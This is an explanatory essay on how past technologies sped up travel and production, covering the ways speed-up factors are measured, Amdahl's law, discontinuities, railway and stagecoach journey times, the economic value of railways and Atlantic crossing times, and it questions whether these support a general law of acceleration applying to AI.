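# How much past technologies sped up travel, communication and production, and whether the record supports a general law

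## What a speed-up figure measures

Since the early nineteenth century, new machines and new ways of organising work have cut the time many tasks take. Railways shortened overland journeys from weeks to days. The electric telegraph delivered news in minutes instead of days. At the Ford Motor Company, the moving assembly line cut the time to assemble a Model T from about 12 hours to 93 minutes. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) often take these standard examples as evidence that technology keeps sharply reducing the time things take, and infer that AI, as the next technology in the series, will do the same for reasoning and decisions.

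*The Invisible Force Behind Every Technology Revolution*, a post by the software vendor FohBoh.ai, is a nearly pure example of inferring a general law from past speed-ups. It says the trip from New York to Chicago took three weeks in 1840 and three days by rail in 1860, repeats the Ford figures, and adds a 1,000-fold gain from spreadsheets and a 10,000-fold gain from cloud computing. It calls the pattern "the beginning of a law" and predicts that AI will exceed all of these gains by orders of magnitude. *AI and Caesar's letter* (adetona, 2025) moves from Roman couriers to railways, which cut a month's journey to days, and then to AI. *The New Pace of Work* puts railways, the internet and AI in one sequence of shortened delays, with AI shortening the time between wanting something and getting a plausible version of it. None of these writers timed anything. Their pieces show what people claim,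 but the claim needs better support because the figures they list come from quite different kinds of measurement.

The general idea is much older than AI. Karl Marx wrote in the *Grundrisse* of the "annihilation of space by time", and the geographer David Harvey developed this into "time–space compression" in *The Condition of Postmodernity* (1990). Harvey argued that businesses seeking new markets and quicker turnover adopt transport and communications that shorten the time it takes to cross a distance. His theory is about capitalism and the experience of distance, and it gives no speed-up factor to test. Another geographer, Doreen Massey, objected that the compression affects people very unequally.

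### Old time over new time

The speed-up factor is the old time divided by the new time for the same task. Cutting the time from ten days to one gives a factor of 10, and cutting it from 12 hours to 93 minutes gives a factor of 7.7.

The two times in a speed-up figure may not be for the same task. The spreadsheet figure in the FohBoh post compares weeks of manual ledger work in 1975 with seconds to revise a model in 1985, but drawing up accounts and changing a number in finished accounts are different jobs. The post's factor of 1,000 also doesn't follow from these times, since a single 40-hour week contains 144,000 seconds.

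"Time" causes more. A teaching example from a business school shows how much can hide in the word. Rajaram (2004), in *Glossary of Basic Definitions in Process Analysis*, describes two roommates who bake cookies to order, a dozen at a time. One mixes and spoons for 8 minutes. The oven takes 10 minutes, of which the other roommate spends 1 loading it. The cookies cool for 5 minutes, and the second roommate packs them in 2 and takes payment in 1. How long does a dozen take? There are three correct answers:

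- 26 minutes of elapsed time, the clock time from the start of the task to its end.
- 12 minutes of labour time, the working time of everyone involved, added together, per unit made (8 for one roommate, 4 for the other).
- 10 minutes between one finished dozen and the next. This is the throughput, the number of units finished per hour however long each one takes: here, six dozen an hour.

The oven sets the throughput. It is the bottleneck, the step that limits the whole process, and if the roommates mixed twice as fast they would still sell six dozen an hour. (Rajaram's term for elapsed time is "throughput time", which invites exactly the confusion that the distinction should prevent.)

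The three quantities can move in opposite directions. Suppose the roommates rent a second oven and bake two dozen at a time. By Rajaram's figures, the first batch takes 31 minutes instead of 26, so each customer waits longer, but output doubles to twelve dozen an hour. The same change is a twofold speed-up in throughput and a slowdown in elapsed time. UMass Lowell's *Process Terminology* links the two measures through Little's law, under which elapsed time equals the number of units in process multiplied by the average time between completions. A factory can therefore finish a car every minute even though each car takes longer than that to build, if enough cars are on the line at once.

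Labour time can also mean either time spent working or time on duty. The two roommates are each on duty for 10 minutes per dozen, 20 minutes in all, and work for 12 of those 20 minutes. If one leaves and the other does everything, the active labour per dozen is still 12 minutes, but the time on duty falls from 20 minutes to 12, a factor of 1.7, even though nobody works any faster. Output falls from 22 batches in a four-hour evening to 18.

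The historical list mixes all of these. For Ford, Utne Reader's *A Quickie History of the Fast Lane* reports a fall from 14 person-hours to 2, which is a measure of labour time. Other popular accounts of the same change give a fall from 12 hours to 93 minutes. For AI, *The Value of AI's Speed Is Underrated* describes a lender who approves loans in minutes instead of days. That is a gain in elapsed time, and because the days were spent waiting, the change may have saved little labour.

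Some figures on the list don't measure how long a task takes. Human Progress' *Ponies to Electrons to Photons* compares a Pony Express horse at 10 miles per hour with a telegraph signal at close to the speed of light, a ratio of about 67 million. But sending a whole message takes longer than sending one pulse. The Atlantic cable of 1858 took 16 hours to send 98 words, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history*, and the fastest ships took a little over a week to cross. By those numbers, the cable carried a message of that length across the ocean roughly ten times faster than a ship.

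A speed-up figure may use record times, the fastest anyone achieved, or typical times, which ordinary users got. For cotton gins, machines that pull the seeds out of cotton fibre, AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* lists three possible measures: cotton ginned per minute under perfect laboratory conditions, cotton ginned per day by users, and cotton ginned per worker per day by users. A new gin could raise the first a great deal and the others hardly at all. Record times are easier to find because people wrote them down, and AI Impacts generally follows the best known performance at each date. Comparing an old typical time with a new record inflates the speed-up, and popular lists seldom make clear whether that has happened.

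### From a factor to an annual rate

A factor without dates gives no pace. If a task became F times faster over T years, the annual improvement rate is the constant yearly gain that would have produced the same result:

r = F^(1/T) − 1

A quantity that grows at a steady annual rate r doubles every ln 2 / ln(1 + r) years, which is its doubling time. The rate here is the growth in speed, so at 900% a year a task runs ten times as fast after one year and takes 90% less time.

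For one and the same tenfold gain, the number of years does all the work:

| Tenfold gain spread over | Annual rate | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 900% | 3.6 months |
| 10 years | 26% | 3 years |
| 30 years | 8% | 9 years |
| 100 years | 2.3% | 30 years |

In a real series, the rate of speed-up depends on the dates chosen. The Geography of Transport Systems' *Mail Delivery Times between New York and San Francisco, 1840-2000 (in days)* gives about 180 days by wagon in the early 1840s, 30 days in 1847 by a sea route with an overland crossing of Panama, and 14 days in 1860 by rail and Pony Express. If "early 1840s" is taken as 1842, mail sped up by 43% a year to 1847, with the change to the sea route, and by 6% a year from then to 1860. Over the whole 18 years the rate is 15% a year, which matches neither period.

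An author who chooses the periods over which to measure speed-ups can also create a false trend, probably without meaning to. The dates and factors in the FohBoh post give annual gains of 10% for rail (sevenfold over 20 years), about 100% for spreadsheets (1,000-fold over ten) and about 150% for cloud computing (10,000-fold over ten). These rates measure different things, so their rise doesn't establish a law of acceleration. The rail figure is for a whole journey, the spreadsheet figure compares two different jobs, and the cloud figure covers only providing hardware, one step in launching a software product.

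### When only one step gets faster

How much that last point matters is a question with an exact answer. Take a process in which a share p of the total time goes to one step, and make that step s times faster while everything else stays as it was. The new total is (1 − p) + p/s of the old one, so the speed-up of the whole is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

Under Amdahl's law, the speed-up of a whole job is limited by the share of time spent on steps that did not get faster. Suppose a job takes ten hours, four of them on one step, and a new machine does that step 8 times faster, in half an hour. The other steps still take six hours, so the job now takes six and a half, a speed-up of 10/6.5, or 1.54. The machine's vendor could truthfully advertise a speed-up of 8, although the customer's whole job would be only 1.54 times faster.

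However fast the step becomes, the whole job can speed up by a factor of at most 1/(1 − p), which is 1.67 for the ten-hour job. University of Missouri–St. Louis' *Moore's Law* states this limit for the case of adding processors to a computer. After the first eightfold improvement, the step takes up less than 8% of the working time, so a second eightfold improvement to it would make the job only 7% faster. Further large gains have to come from speeding up other steps.

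Gene Amdahl (1967), then at IBM, argued against building computers out of many processors working side by side. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed were for housekeeping, the management of data, and this share had barely changed in ten years. He thought a special-purpose machine might halve the share but was unlikely to cut it to a third, and the housekeeping apparently had to run in sequence. So even with unlimited processors for everything else, throughput could rise only five to seven times. Halving 40% leaves 20%, and 1/0.2 is 5. The paper contains no equations; the formula came later. Amdahl's 40% is the part that extra processors cannot speed up, whereas the 40% in the ten-hour job is the part that the machine does speed up.

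The same logic applies to economies, at least roughly. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts found that steam raised British productivity later and by less than scholars had believed, with the gains arriving only after 1830. According to an IMF article (2025), this was because steam-powered sectors at first made up only a small fraction of the economy. With p that small, even a large s had little effect on overall productivity.

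Amdahl's formula rests on two assumptions that limit its use in history. The first is that the amount of work is fixed. In a note to a 2007 reprint of Amdahl's paper, Justin Rattner of Intel pointed out that when users give a parallel machine larger problems, the sequential part shrinks to a negligible share of the work. When a step becomes easier, people often do far more of it. The second assumption is that the other steps stay the same, but over decades they change. In the IMF's example, firms got the full benefit of electrification only after they had revamped their production lines. Amdahl's law is therefore best read as a limit on what a new technology does to an existing process soon after it arrives. The limit is much weaker once people have rebuilt the process around the technology.

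### Jumps, steady rates and acceleration

A discontinuity is a jump above an earlier trend, measured in years of progress at the old rate. In an example from AI Impacts, a measure stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by 2 units a year, until a new development took it to 800. That 200-unit gain would have taken 100 years at the old rate but took five, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) classes discontinuities of 10 to 100 years as moderate and those of 100 years or more as large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough that the new point plainly departed from it.

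The figure depends as much on how slow past progress was as on the size of the jump. A sudden tenfold gain is worth about 230 years of progress on a trend of 1% a year, 30 years on a trend of 8%, and 7 years on a trend of 40%, which is too few to qualify.

A speed-up figure also depends on the curve the analyst fits to past data. Using Royal Navy ships as a stand-in for ships in general, AI Impacts found that the steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if they had been following a hyperbola, whose percentage growth rate keeps rising. AI Impacts also looked for cases that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its tallies give at best an upper bound on how common jumps are.

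People make the same conversion informally. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) posted a remark that AI had cut a piece of development work from 4 days to 20 minutes, equivalent to about ten years of Moore's law, the long-running doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. That is right if a working day is eight hours and the doubling takes 18 months, since the speed-up is then a factor of 96, or 9.9 years. Counting 24-hour days and a doubling every two years gives a factor of 288, or 16 years.

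Two general claims about pace recur in the literature. The steady-rate claim is that each technology improves by its own roughly constant percentage each year. The acceleration claim is that newer technologies improve at ever higher rates, or that technological progress as a whole keeps speeding up.

Growth accelerates only when the percentage rate itself rises. People easily mistake steady percentage growth for acceleration because it looks explosive on an ordinary graph. A technology that improves by 8% a year doubles every nine years throughout, so its absolute gains grow even though its rate is constant. *Jolting Technologies* (2025), a paper about AI progress, requires a rising percentage rate. Its definition excludes even t·e^(kt), which pulls ahead of the exponential e^(kt) but has a percentage growth rate, k + 1/t, that declines over time.

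Either claim could be true without the other. If each technology kept its own constant rate but newer ones had higher rates, progress as a whole would accelerate even though no single technology did. If rates varied between technologies but did not tend to rise over the years, only the steady-rate claim would hold. Under the steady-rate claim, a forecaster would learn AI's rate by measuring AI, and the railway's rate would have little bearing on it. Only the acceleration claim makes the older cases a reason to expect a higher rate from the next technology.

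The usual evidence for acceleration is a timeline. The World Economic Forum (2023) published one, also carried by Our World in Data, that shows thousands of years between agriculture, writing and the wheel, then many inventions after 1800. Such a timeline dates a selection of inventions but doesn't measure how fast any of them improved. People's impression that they are living through an unprecedented acceleration is even weaker evidence, because earlier generations had it too. American Heritage's *Letter From the Editor*, written around 2000 in response to talk of "Internet time", argued that the first railways had changed the world as quickly as the computer was then changing it. It quoted Henry David Thoreau, who had wondered whether people talked and thought faster in the railway depot than they had in the stagecoach office.

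## Railways and overland travel times

When Britain's first railways opened, stagecoaches were already about five times faster than in the 1750s, so the railway's speed-up factor depends heavily on which period's coaches it is compared with. The London to Manchester route illustrates this well because figures for it cover both the coaching and railway eras.

### London to Manchester

In 1754 a group of Manchester men started a "flying coach" to London. The trip took four and a half days, according to an article in the Victorian magazine *All the Year Round* (Dickens Journals Online). Wilkes (2017) writes that the town's first stagecoach service began in 1760 and took merchants to London in three days, "if God permit", and that Pickford's coach took two days by the late 1770s. By 1821 the trip took 26 hours, according to Wicked William's *Stagecoach Travel*.

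Better evidence is available from 1836. Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, computerised every weekday journey on 50 important routes in England and Wales, including London to Manchester, using a directory of stagecoach services for 1836 and Bradshaw's railway timetables for 1850, 1870, 1887 and 1910. He excluded any coach or train that a later departure would overtake, since nobody would choose it. He calculated speed as straight-line distance divided by journey time, so a more direct line counts as faster even if its trains run no faster. By this measure, coaches averaged 7.8 miles per hour (mph) in 1836, and trains averaged 22.7 mph in 1850 and 36.9 mph in 1910.

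London and Manchester are about 163 miles apart in a straight line. The table's rows for 1836 to 1910 are estimates, made by applying Leunig's averages for 50 routes to that distance. The best expresses between two such large cities were probably faster.

| Date | Service | Elapsed time | Factor over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1754 | "Flying coach" | 4.5 days | |
| 1760 | Stagecoach | 3 days | 1.5 |
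| Late 1770s | Pickford's coach | 2 days | 1.5 |
| 1821 | Coach | 26 hours | 1.8 |
| 1836 | Coach (average speed) | 21 hours | 1.2 |
| 1850 | Train (average speed) | 7.2 hours | 2.9 |
| 1887 | Train (average speed) | 5.0 hours | 1.4 |
| 1910 | Train (average speed) | 4.4 hours | 1.1 |
| Today | Train | A little over 2 hours | About 2 |

The journey became 5.2 times quicker in the last 82 years of coaching and a further 2.9 times quicker with the change to trains. The 1910 train was 24 times quicker than the 1754 coach, but in proportional terms about half of that gain came before the railway. The railway's gain was more sudden. Journey speed improved by about 2% a year from 1754 to 1836, 8% a year from 1836 to 1850, and less than 1% a year from 1850 to 1910.

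### What better roads contributed

Most of the coaches' gain came from no longer stopping for the night. *A travel revolution* (Rosevear, Bogart and Shaw-Taylor, 2018) gives average coach speeds of under 5 mph on journeys to London in 1755 and about 10 mph across most of the country by the 1830s. Manchester was roughly 185 miles from London by road. At 5 mph, the flying coach would have been moving for 37 of the 108 hours in its four-and-a-half-day journey, and its passengers must have spent most of the rest at inns. The 1821 coach covered the same road in 26 hours. So speed on the road rose by a factor of perhaps 1.4, or a little more, while total journey time fell by a factor of 4.2.

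Driving at night was safe only on long stretches of reliable road, which the turnpike trusts provided. These were local bodies that Parliament empowered to improve and maintain main roads, and they charged tolls to pay for the work. The trusts spread fastest between 1750 and 1770. Before the trusts, according to *The development of the railway network in Britain*, most people who could afford to travel went on horseback, in daylight, and rarely averaged more than 3 mph. Coachbuilders were slow to respond to the better roads, and steel springs did not allow lighter and faster vehicles until the mid-1760s, according to Rosevear and colleagues. Operators also began to change horses every 10 to 12 miles.

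The effect of better roads is hard to separate from that of better coaches, because a light sprung coach needs a smooth road. Bogart (2004) comes closest to separating them, though for freight rather than passenger travel. He reports that passenger travel times fell by 60% in this period, a factor of 2.5, and real freight charges fell by 40%. He attributes an average fall of 20% in freight charges to the turnpike trusts, or roughly half of the total.

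Many of the coaching figures are weak evidence because they come from advertisements. A 1734 notice quoted by Great North Road advertised a nine-day trip from Edinburgh to London, supposedly three days faster than any other coach. In 1754 another operator advertised ten days in summer and twelve in winter, according to Jane Austen's World's *18th century road and coach improvements* (2008). The first operator was probably too optimistic, since the trip is unlikely to have become slower. By the end of the coaching era the same 400 miles took about 40 hours, a sixth of the time advertised for summer 1754.

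Timetables are better sources than advertisements, but they also give intended rather than actual times. Leunig thinks trains kept to their schedules better than coaches did. If so, his figures slightly understate the railway's gain.

### Record speeds and ordinary journeys

Popular accounts of early railways tend to quote record speeds. *The Rate of Technological Improvement before and after the 1830s* (Lienhard, 1979) lists 29 mph for Stephenson's *Rocket* in 1829 and a claimed 112.5 mph for the American Empire State Express in 1893. That is a factor of 3.9 in 64 years, or 2.1% a year, about the rate Lienhard fitted to land-speed records in general.

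Passenger train speeds rose much less. On Leunig's 50 important routes, average speed rose by a factor of 1.6 between 1850 and 1910, or 0.8% a year. To sample minor journeys, he also looked up the first train to arrive after 7 a.m. in each of 222 towns. Those trains averaged 17.8 mph in 1850 and 20.4 mph in 1910, a gain of 15%. They stopped at more stations, and a more powerful locomotive does little to speed up a train that stops often.

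Including waiting time lowers the speeds further. Leunig counted the gap between when a passenger wanted to leave and when the train left as extra time on board, but at less than its full length, because people can do something useful while they wait at home. A half-hour gap counts as 23 minutes and a twelve-hour gap as 82. On this basis, the average speed on minor journeys was 11.7 mph in 1887 and 13.0 mph in 1910. With waiting included, an ordinary traveller on a branch line in the 1890s therefore averaged about a ninth of the speed claimed for the Empire State Express.

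Waiting hardly changes the comparison with coaches, however, because people had to wait for coaches too. Across all journeys in 1850, trains were 2.6 times as fast as coaches without waiting and 2.7 times with it. (The second figure rests on a guess that minor routes had one coach a day.)

The speed-up depends much more on whether passengers would otherwise have taken a coach or walked. Leunig argues that third-class passengers, who accounted for half of all passenger miles in 1865, would have walked rather than paid for a coach seat. The manager of one northern railway told a parliamentary committee that his third-class passengers were mostly handloom weavers who would otherwise have walked into Manchester once a week, and that each saved at least half a day by taking the train. At 22.4 mph by rail and 2.5 mph on foot, such passengers travelled 9 times as fast by train, compared with 2.9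 times for those who would have taken a coach. For all passengers in 1865, the factor was 5.9.

### New York to Chicago

The usual source for US travel times is a set of maps in Paullin and Wright's *Atlas of the Historical Geography of the United States* (1932). Each map is centred on New York, with lines joining the places a traveller could reach in the same time. The maps cover 1800, 1830, 1857 and 1930, with separate rail and air maps for 1930. Carter and Sutch's *Travel times between New York City and other selected cities* gives figures for the first three of those years. The journey from New York to Chicago took 42 days in 1800, 19 days in 1830 and 2 days in 1857.

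The factors are 2.2 for the first interval and 9.5 for the second. Newberry Library's *Rivers, Roads, and Rates of Travel, 1932* attributes the changes before 1830 to post roads, steamboats and the Erie Canal, and those from 1830 to 1857 to railways. So on this route the railway did far more than the improvements that preceded it, whereas between London and Manchester it did less. (The FohBoh post's fall from three weeks to three days is of the right order for Chicago, and if anything modest.)

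American roads were probably a large part of the difference. The historian Gordon Wood, quoted in Cafe Hayek's *Quotation of the Day* (2025), put the average stagecoach of the early republic at 2 to 3 mph, so New York to Philadelphia could take at least three days. Teach US History's *Historical Background on Traveling in the Early 19th Century* gives 8 or 9 mph as the speed a coach might reach on a good road, in good weather and with rested horses, and 15 to 20 mph for the trains of the 1830s. Those trains were about twice as fast as a coach at its best and about seven times as fast as an average one, so the reported speedup depends on which coach is used for comparison.

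Progress was slower after 1857. The Newberry Library reads the atlas as putting St. Louis about three days from New York that year, and Quartz's *How far you could get from New York in one day* reads the city as just within a day's train ride in 1930. Travel time thus fell by a factor of 3 in 73 years, or 1.5% a year. Bulcranium (2013) gives roughly 12 hours by car and two and a half by air for the trip from New York to Chicago today, which are 4 and 19 times quicker than the train of 1857. The flight time excludes getting to the airport and through security, and adding three hours for that reduces the 19 to 9.

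Paullin's team drew the maps from dozens of historical sources and filled the gaps with what the Newberry Library calls "artful estimation". For the colonial post roads, they relied mainly on the maps and journals of one man, Hugh Finlay. A traveller's journal records an actual trip, unlike an advertisement, but it covers only the roads and season in which he travelled. Putting New York at the centre of every map also exaggerates its importance in 1800, when the country had several regional networks. Carter and Sutch probably don't provide an independent check, because their years and their figure of ten days to Charleston in 1800 match Paullin's. The Chicago figure for 1800 is especially doubtful as a typical time, because the city did not yet exist.

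### The transcontinental railway

The railway that joined the two American coasts in 1869 is usually said to have cut the trip from months to a week. If the week is right, the speedup depends on which earlier journey is used for comparison. The wagon journey of the early 1840s took about 180 days, according to the mail figures quoted earlier, which makes the railway 26 times faster. But Carter and Sutch put the trip from New York to San Francisco at only 28 days in 1857, which makes the railway 4 times faster.

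Travellers had already cut the journey from six months to one by taking ships and crossing Panama, but the usual claim includes that reduction in the railway's effect. The 28-day figure is also uncertain. A reader commenting on Ptak (2012), a blog post about Paullin's maps, put the time at less than three weeks, based on what seems to be the 1857 map. That would make the speedup factor less than 3.

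"Months to a week" is a fair description for a family who would otherwise have gone by wagon, much as a factor of 9 is fair for the Manchester weavers. For anyone who could pay for the steamer, the railway cut the trip from a month to a week. Aircraft later brought a larger gain than the one from steamer to train. Quartz reports that by 1934 TWA could fly passengers from New York to Los Angeles in 18 hours with three stops, about nine times faster than a week on the train.

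### What the speed was worth

Economic historians have tried to estimate the value of railways through the social saving, the extra amount a society would have had to spend to move the same people and goods without them. They work out what a given year's traffic would have cost by the next best means of transport and subtract what it cost by rail.

*Growth Off the Rails* (Hornbeck and Rotemberg 2024) reports that Robert Fogel's classic 1964 study of the United States found that doing without railways in 1890 would have cost 2.7% of national output. The figure surprised people who thought railways were indispensable. It is easier to reconcile with a ninefold speed-up to Chicago because the main concern was freight, much of which could have gone by water, slowly and cheaply. Much of Fogel's total is the lost value of farmland too far from water, which he assumed farmers would have abandoned.

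Fogel's method tends to overstate the benefit, because it assumes that people would have made every journey and shipped every load even at the higher price. He supplied a correction. Suppose that travel falls in proportion as its cost rises, so that doubling the cost halves the travel. If transport without railways costs φ times as much as with them, the true gain to users is a fraction

ln φ / (φ − 1)

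of the social saving. With φ = 3, that is 55%.

Leunig counted passengers' time, which Gary Hawke had left out of the first estimate for England and Wales. Hawke reasoned that workers could not choose their hours, so faster travel gave them only more leisure. Leunig replies that people value leisure, as their willingness to pay for faster travel shows. American passengers, for example, overwhelmingly took the train even though fares on canals and steamboats were lower. He values an hour of working time at the hourly wage, an hour of leisure time spent in a coach or train at half the wage, and an hour of leisure time spent walking at the full wage.

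By this estimate, railway passengers saved 485 million hours in 1865, with third-class passengers accounting for four-fifths of the total. The time was worth £15.5 million, a little over 2% of national income in England and Wales. Savings on fares were worth about as much again, but went entirely to better-off passengers, because third-class passengers would otherwise have walked for free. By 1912 the time saved had reached 5 billion hours a year, worth just over 10% of national income, and savings on fares brought the total to 14%. With Fogel's correction, the gain to travellers was 6%.

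The total saving rose from about 5% in 1865 to 14%, mainly because the number of poorer passengers grew. Faster trains explain little of the rise, since speeds improved only modestly. Most of the saving never appeared in measured income. In a later survey of such estimates, Leunig points out that saving leisure time makes people better off by the stated amount without raising measured national income.

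The estimates depend heavily on their assumptions. If walkers averaged 2 mph instead of 2.5, the hours saved in 1865 rise by more than a fifth. Other defensible guesses about third-class passengers' wages raise or lower the 1912 figure for time savings by 16%. Some of those passengers would also have owned bicycles by 1912, so they need not have walked. In his own estimate for 1865, 5.8% of national income, Hawke mistakenly used the price of hiring a whole carriage for a mile as the price per passenger, which accounts for much of the figure.

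Dave Donaldson and Richard Hornbeck used land prices to study the effect of railways in the United States. They worked out the cheapest freight route between every pair of counties, by rail or water, and used these routes to measure each county's "market access", or how cheaply it could trade with all the others. Then they estimated how much farmland rose in value as a county's access improved between 1870 and 1890. If a railway makes a farm's crops cheaper to sell, the price of the farm should rise to reflect that benefit, so they didn't need to price each shipment.

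Donaldson and Hornbeck lowered their estimate of the railways' economic contribution as they revised their paper. In a preliminary draft of *Railroads and American Economic Growth*, Donaldson and Hornbeck (2012) estimated that removing all railways in 1890 would have cut the value of farmland by 73% and national output by 6.3%, more than double Fogel's 2.7%. In the 2013 working paper, they put the loss of land value at 64% and calculated that new canals would have offset only 13% of it and better country roads 20%. In the final version, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2016, they put the loss at 60%. Hornbeck and Rotemberg translate this into 3.2% of national output, which is close to Fogel's figure although the method was quite different. The land figure fell by less than a fifth while the output figure halved, so most of the revision to the output figure must come from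 how land values were converted into output.

Hornbeck then reopened the question with Martin Rotemberg. The earlier American estimates both assume that the rest of the economy was efficient, so that one more dollar spent on labour and materials would have produced a dollar's worth of goods. But in census data, manufacturers in the average county spent only about 80 cents on inputs, including capital, for every dollar of revenue, which suggests that something such as scarce credit or weak competition was keeping factories too small. When cheaper transport led those factories to expand, the country gained more than the saving on freight. On this argument, Fogel's figure is no longer an upper bound. Holding the American population fixed, Hornbeck and Rotemberg put the loss without railways at 5.5% in addition to Fogel's 2.7%.

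They also give a figure of 27%, for a case in which fewer people would have come to the United States without railways. The gap between 5.5% and 27% comes entirely from different assumptions about population. The second case assumes that workers would be no worse off without railways, but that the country would have fewer of them, along with less capital and fewer factories. The 27% figure is therefore of little use for judging living standards.

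Much of the disagreement is about what to count. Fogel, like Donaldson and Hornbeck, measures mostly what cheap freight did for farms and shippers. Hornbeck and Rotemberg add the growth of manufacturing, while Leunig leaves freight out and counts passengers' travel time. Only Leunig's figure depends directly on speed. The American estimates would be much the same if the trains had run at half the speed for the same rates. For freight, the fall in price was in any case a larger change than the gain in speed. Bogart finds that moving a ton one mile by rail in 1870 cost a twentieth, in real terms, of what it had cost by wagon in 1700.

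## Atlantic crossings by sail, steam and air

Passenger crossings of the North Atlantic provide a longer record of travel times than any railway route. The record runs from sail through steam and piston aircraft to jets, and the fastest scheduled service ended in 2003 without a replacement. It begins in January 1818, when the Black Ball Line of New York started running packets, sailing ships that left for Liverpool on fixed dates whether or not they were full. Over the first ten years, the packets averaged 23 days eastward and 40 days westward, according to GG Archives' *The Black Ball Line*. A jet takes about seven hours, nearly 140 times as fast as the packets' westward trip.

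The best figures for ordinary passengers between those dates come from Hatton's *Time on the Crossing* (2023). He matched departure dates from Liverpool with arrival dates in New York for about 5,000 voyages by emigrant ships between 1853 and 1913.

| Date | Service | Typical time | Factor over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1818–28 | Sailing packet | 40 days | |
| 1853–69 | Emigrant sailing ship | 38.8 days | 1.0 |
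| 1856–69 | Emigrant steamer | 14.9 days | 2.6 |
| 1913 | Steamer (average) | 8.4 days | 1.8 |
| 1929 | Express liner | 5 days | 1.7 |
| 1946 | Piston airliner | 15 hours | 8 |
| From 1958 | Jet | 7 hours | 2.2 |
| 1977–2003 | Concorde | 3.5 hours | 2.0 |
| Since 2003 | Jet | 7 hours | 0.5 |

The times in the table are not strictly comparable. The ship times up to 1913 are for westward voyages, against the wind. The five days for 1929 is the crossing time that the owners of the German liners *Bremen* and *Europa* intended. The piston time is Pan American's schedule for the Lockheed Constellation from New York to London, with a tailwind and fuel stops. Jets take six to eight hours depending on direction, according to Fast Company's *Boom Supersonic’s flight plan has to be measured in years*. The factor of 8 between liner and aircraft is therefore approximate, but it is clearly the largest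 step in the table.

### How steam replaced sail

The average emigrant voyage shortened from 41.7 days in 1853 to 16.0 days in 1869, a speed-up of about 6% a year. The average fell because steamers took over the route, so the spread of a single new technology over a dozen years produced what looks like rapid and fairly steady progress. Steamers made 1 of the 133 voyages that Hatton could time in 1856, and 197 of the 213 in 1869. Their own average fell only from 14.9 days in 1857 to 14.0 in 1869, and sailing ships were no faster at the end of the period than at the start.

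Price probably explains much of the delay. In 1863 a place in steerage, the cheapest class, cost £3.50 by sail and £6 by steam. The steamer saved three and a half weeks. At average British earnings of £0.72 a week, that time was worth £2.53, almost exactly the difference in fare. So an emigrant on average wages gained little overall by paying for speed, and a poorer one was better off going by sail. Early steamers also had little room for steerage passengers.

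The factor of 2.6 applies only to the westward voyage. Sailing ships bound for New York often went far south to find favourable winds, while steamers could take a more direct course. Eastward, where the packets needed only 23 days, a steamer that took 15 would have been 1.5 times as fast. But average times leave out the gain in reliability. In 1853 the slowest ship that Hatton timed took 67 days and the fastest 28. The standard deviation of voyage times, a measure of how widely they varied, fell from 7.5 days that year to 1.4 in 1913.

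### Record speeds

AI Impacts' *Historic trends in transatlantic passenger travel* (2019) tracks record speeds instead of typical crossing times. It includes any craft that carried a living person across the ocean, or very probably could have. For 1841 to 1909 it uses the Blue Riband, an unofficial title for the passenger liner with the highest average speed in regular service. The westward record rose over those years from 9.8 to 26.1 knots (nautical miles per hour), or 1.5% a year. Owners competed hard for the title, and the gains came in small steps. Only the *Oregon*, in 1884, was at least ten years ahead of the trend.

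AI Impacts found seven discontinuities in all:

| Date | Craft | Speed in knots | Years of progress at the earlier rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1493 | Columbus's second voyage | 5.8 | 1,465 |
| 1884 | *Oregon* (steamship) | 18.6 | 10 |
| 1919 | First non-stop flight | 106 | 351 |
| 1938 | Focke-Wulf Condor | 174 | 19 |
| 1945 | Lockheed Constellation | 288 | 25 |
| 1973 | Concorde | 1,035 | 19 |
| 1974 | SR-71 (military jet) | 1,569 | 21 |

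In 1919 two British airmen, John Alcock and Arthur Brown, flew a modified bomber from Newfoundland to Ireland in just under 16 hours, at four times the speed of the record liner. As with the *Great Eastern*, the size of the discontinuity in years depends on the curve fitted to earlier records, and AI Impacts appears to have used a straight line here. Liner records rose by about 0.24 knots a year between 1841 and 1909, and at that pace the extra 80 knots would have taken about 330 years. At a steady 1.5% a year, they would have taken 97 years. Ten years had already passed since the last liner record, so the discontinuity would be 87 years, below the 100 that AI Impacts requires for a large one. The flight was well ahead of the trend on either curve, but the estimate of "about 350 years" is much less certain than it sounds.

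Concorde was more than three times as fast as the Constellation, but this jump equals only 19 years of progress at the previous rate, because aircraft records were already rising quickly. They rose from 106 knots in 1919 to 1,035 in 1973, or 4.3% a year, nearly three times the liners' rate. AI Impacts has no records for the 15 years before Concorde, so it checked whether missing flights could explain the jump. The fastest subsonic crossing, in 1979, was much slower than Concorde and used an aircraft from 1965. If someone had set the same record in 1965, Concorde would still have been about 20 years ahead of the trend.

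The largest figure in the table, 1,465 years, has little to do with technology. Columbus reached land where he did by accident in 1492. When he crossed faster in 1493, he knew where he was going and his crew had experience of the route. Chance also matters. Sailing times on one route in 1853 varied by a factor of more than two, so a second voyage can easily beat the first by a wide margin in much the same ships. AI Impacts points out that if there had been a long history of earlier crossings, Columbus's 1492 voyage would not have been a record to beat. The very slow progress of the preceding centuries inflates the figure further.

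AI Impacts collected the data from online sources and says it has not verified them. The data for the Blue Riband years are probably the most complete. Between Columbus and 1841, the records come from a database of more than 36,000 slave voyages. Only three of those voyages set records, and all three were so much faster than the rest that they may be errors, so AI Impacts measured no discontinuities in that period. The dates and sizes of the later jumps are good enough to show the general pattern, but there could well have been earlier jumps that nobody recorded.

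### What passengers actually got

Steam at first barely improved record crossing times. In 1830 the packet *Columbia*, helped by a long spell of easterly winds, crossed in just under 16 days. In 1838 the *Sirius*, which most lists count as the first steam record-holder, took more than 18 days, and the *Great Western* took 15 and a half. Judged by these records, steam sped up the crossing by a factor of 1.03 at best, but the factor for the typical emigrant was 2.6. Hatton calculates that the average westward voyage did not fall to 16 days until 1869, 31 years after the *Great Western*'s crossing.

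Later, by contrast, record speeds rose while typical crossing times barely changed. The record rose by 19% between 1894 and 1909, when Cunard's *Mauretania* set it at 26.1 knots. The average voyage from Liverpool took 8.3 days in 1894 and 8.4 in 1913.

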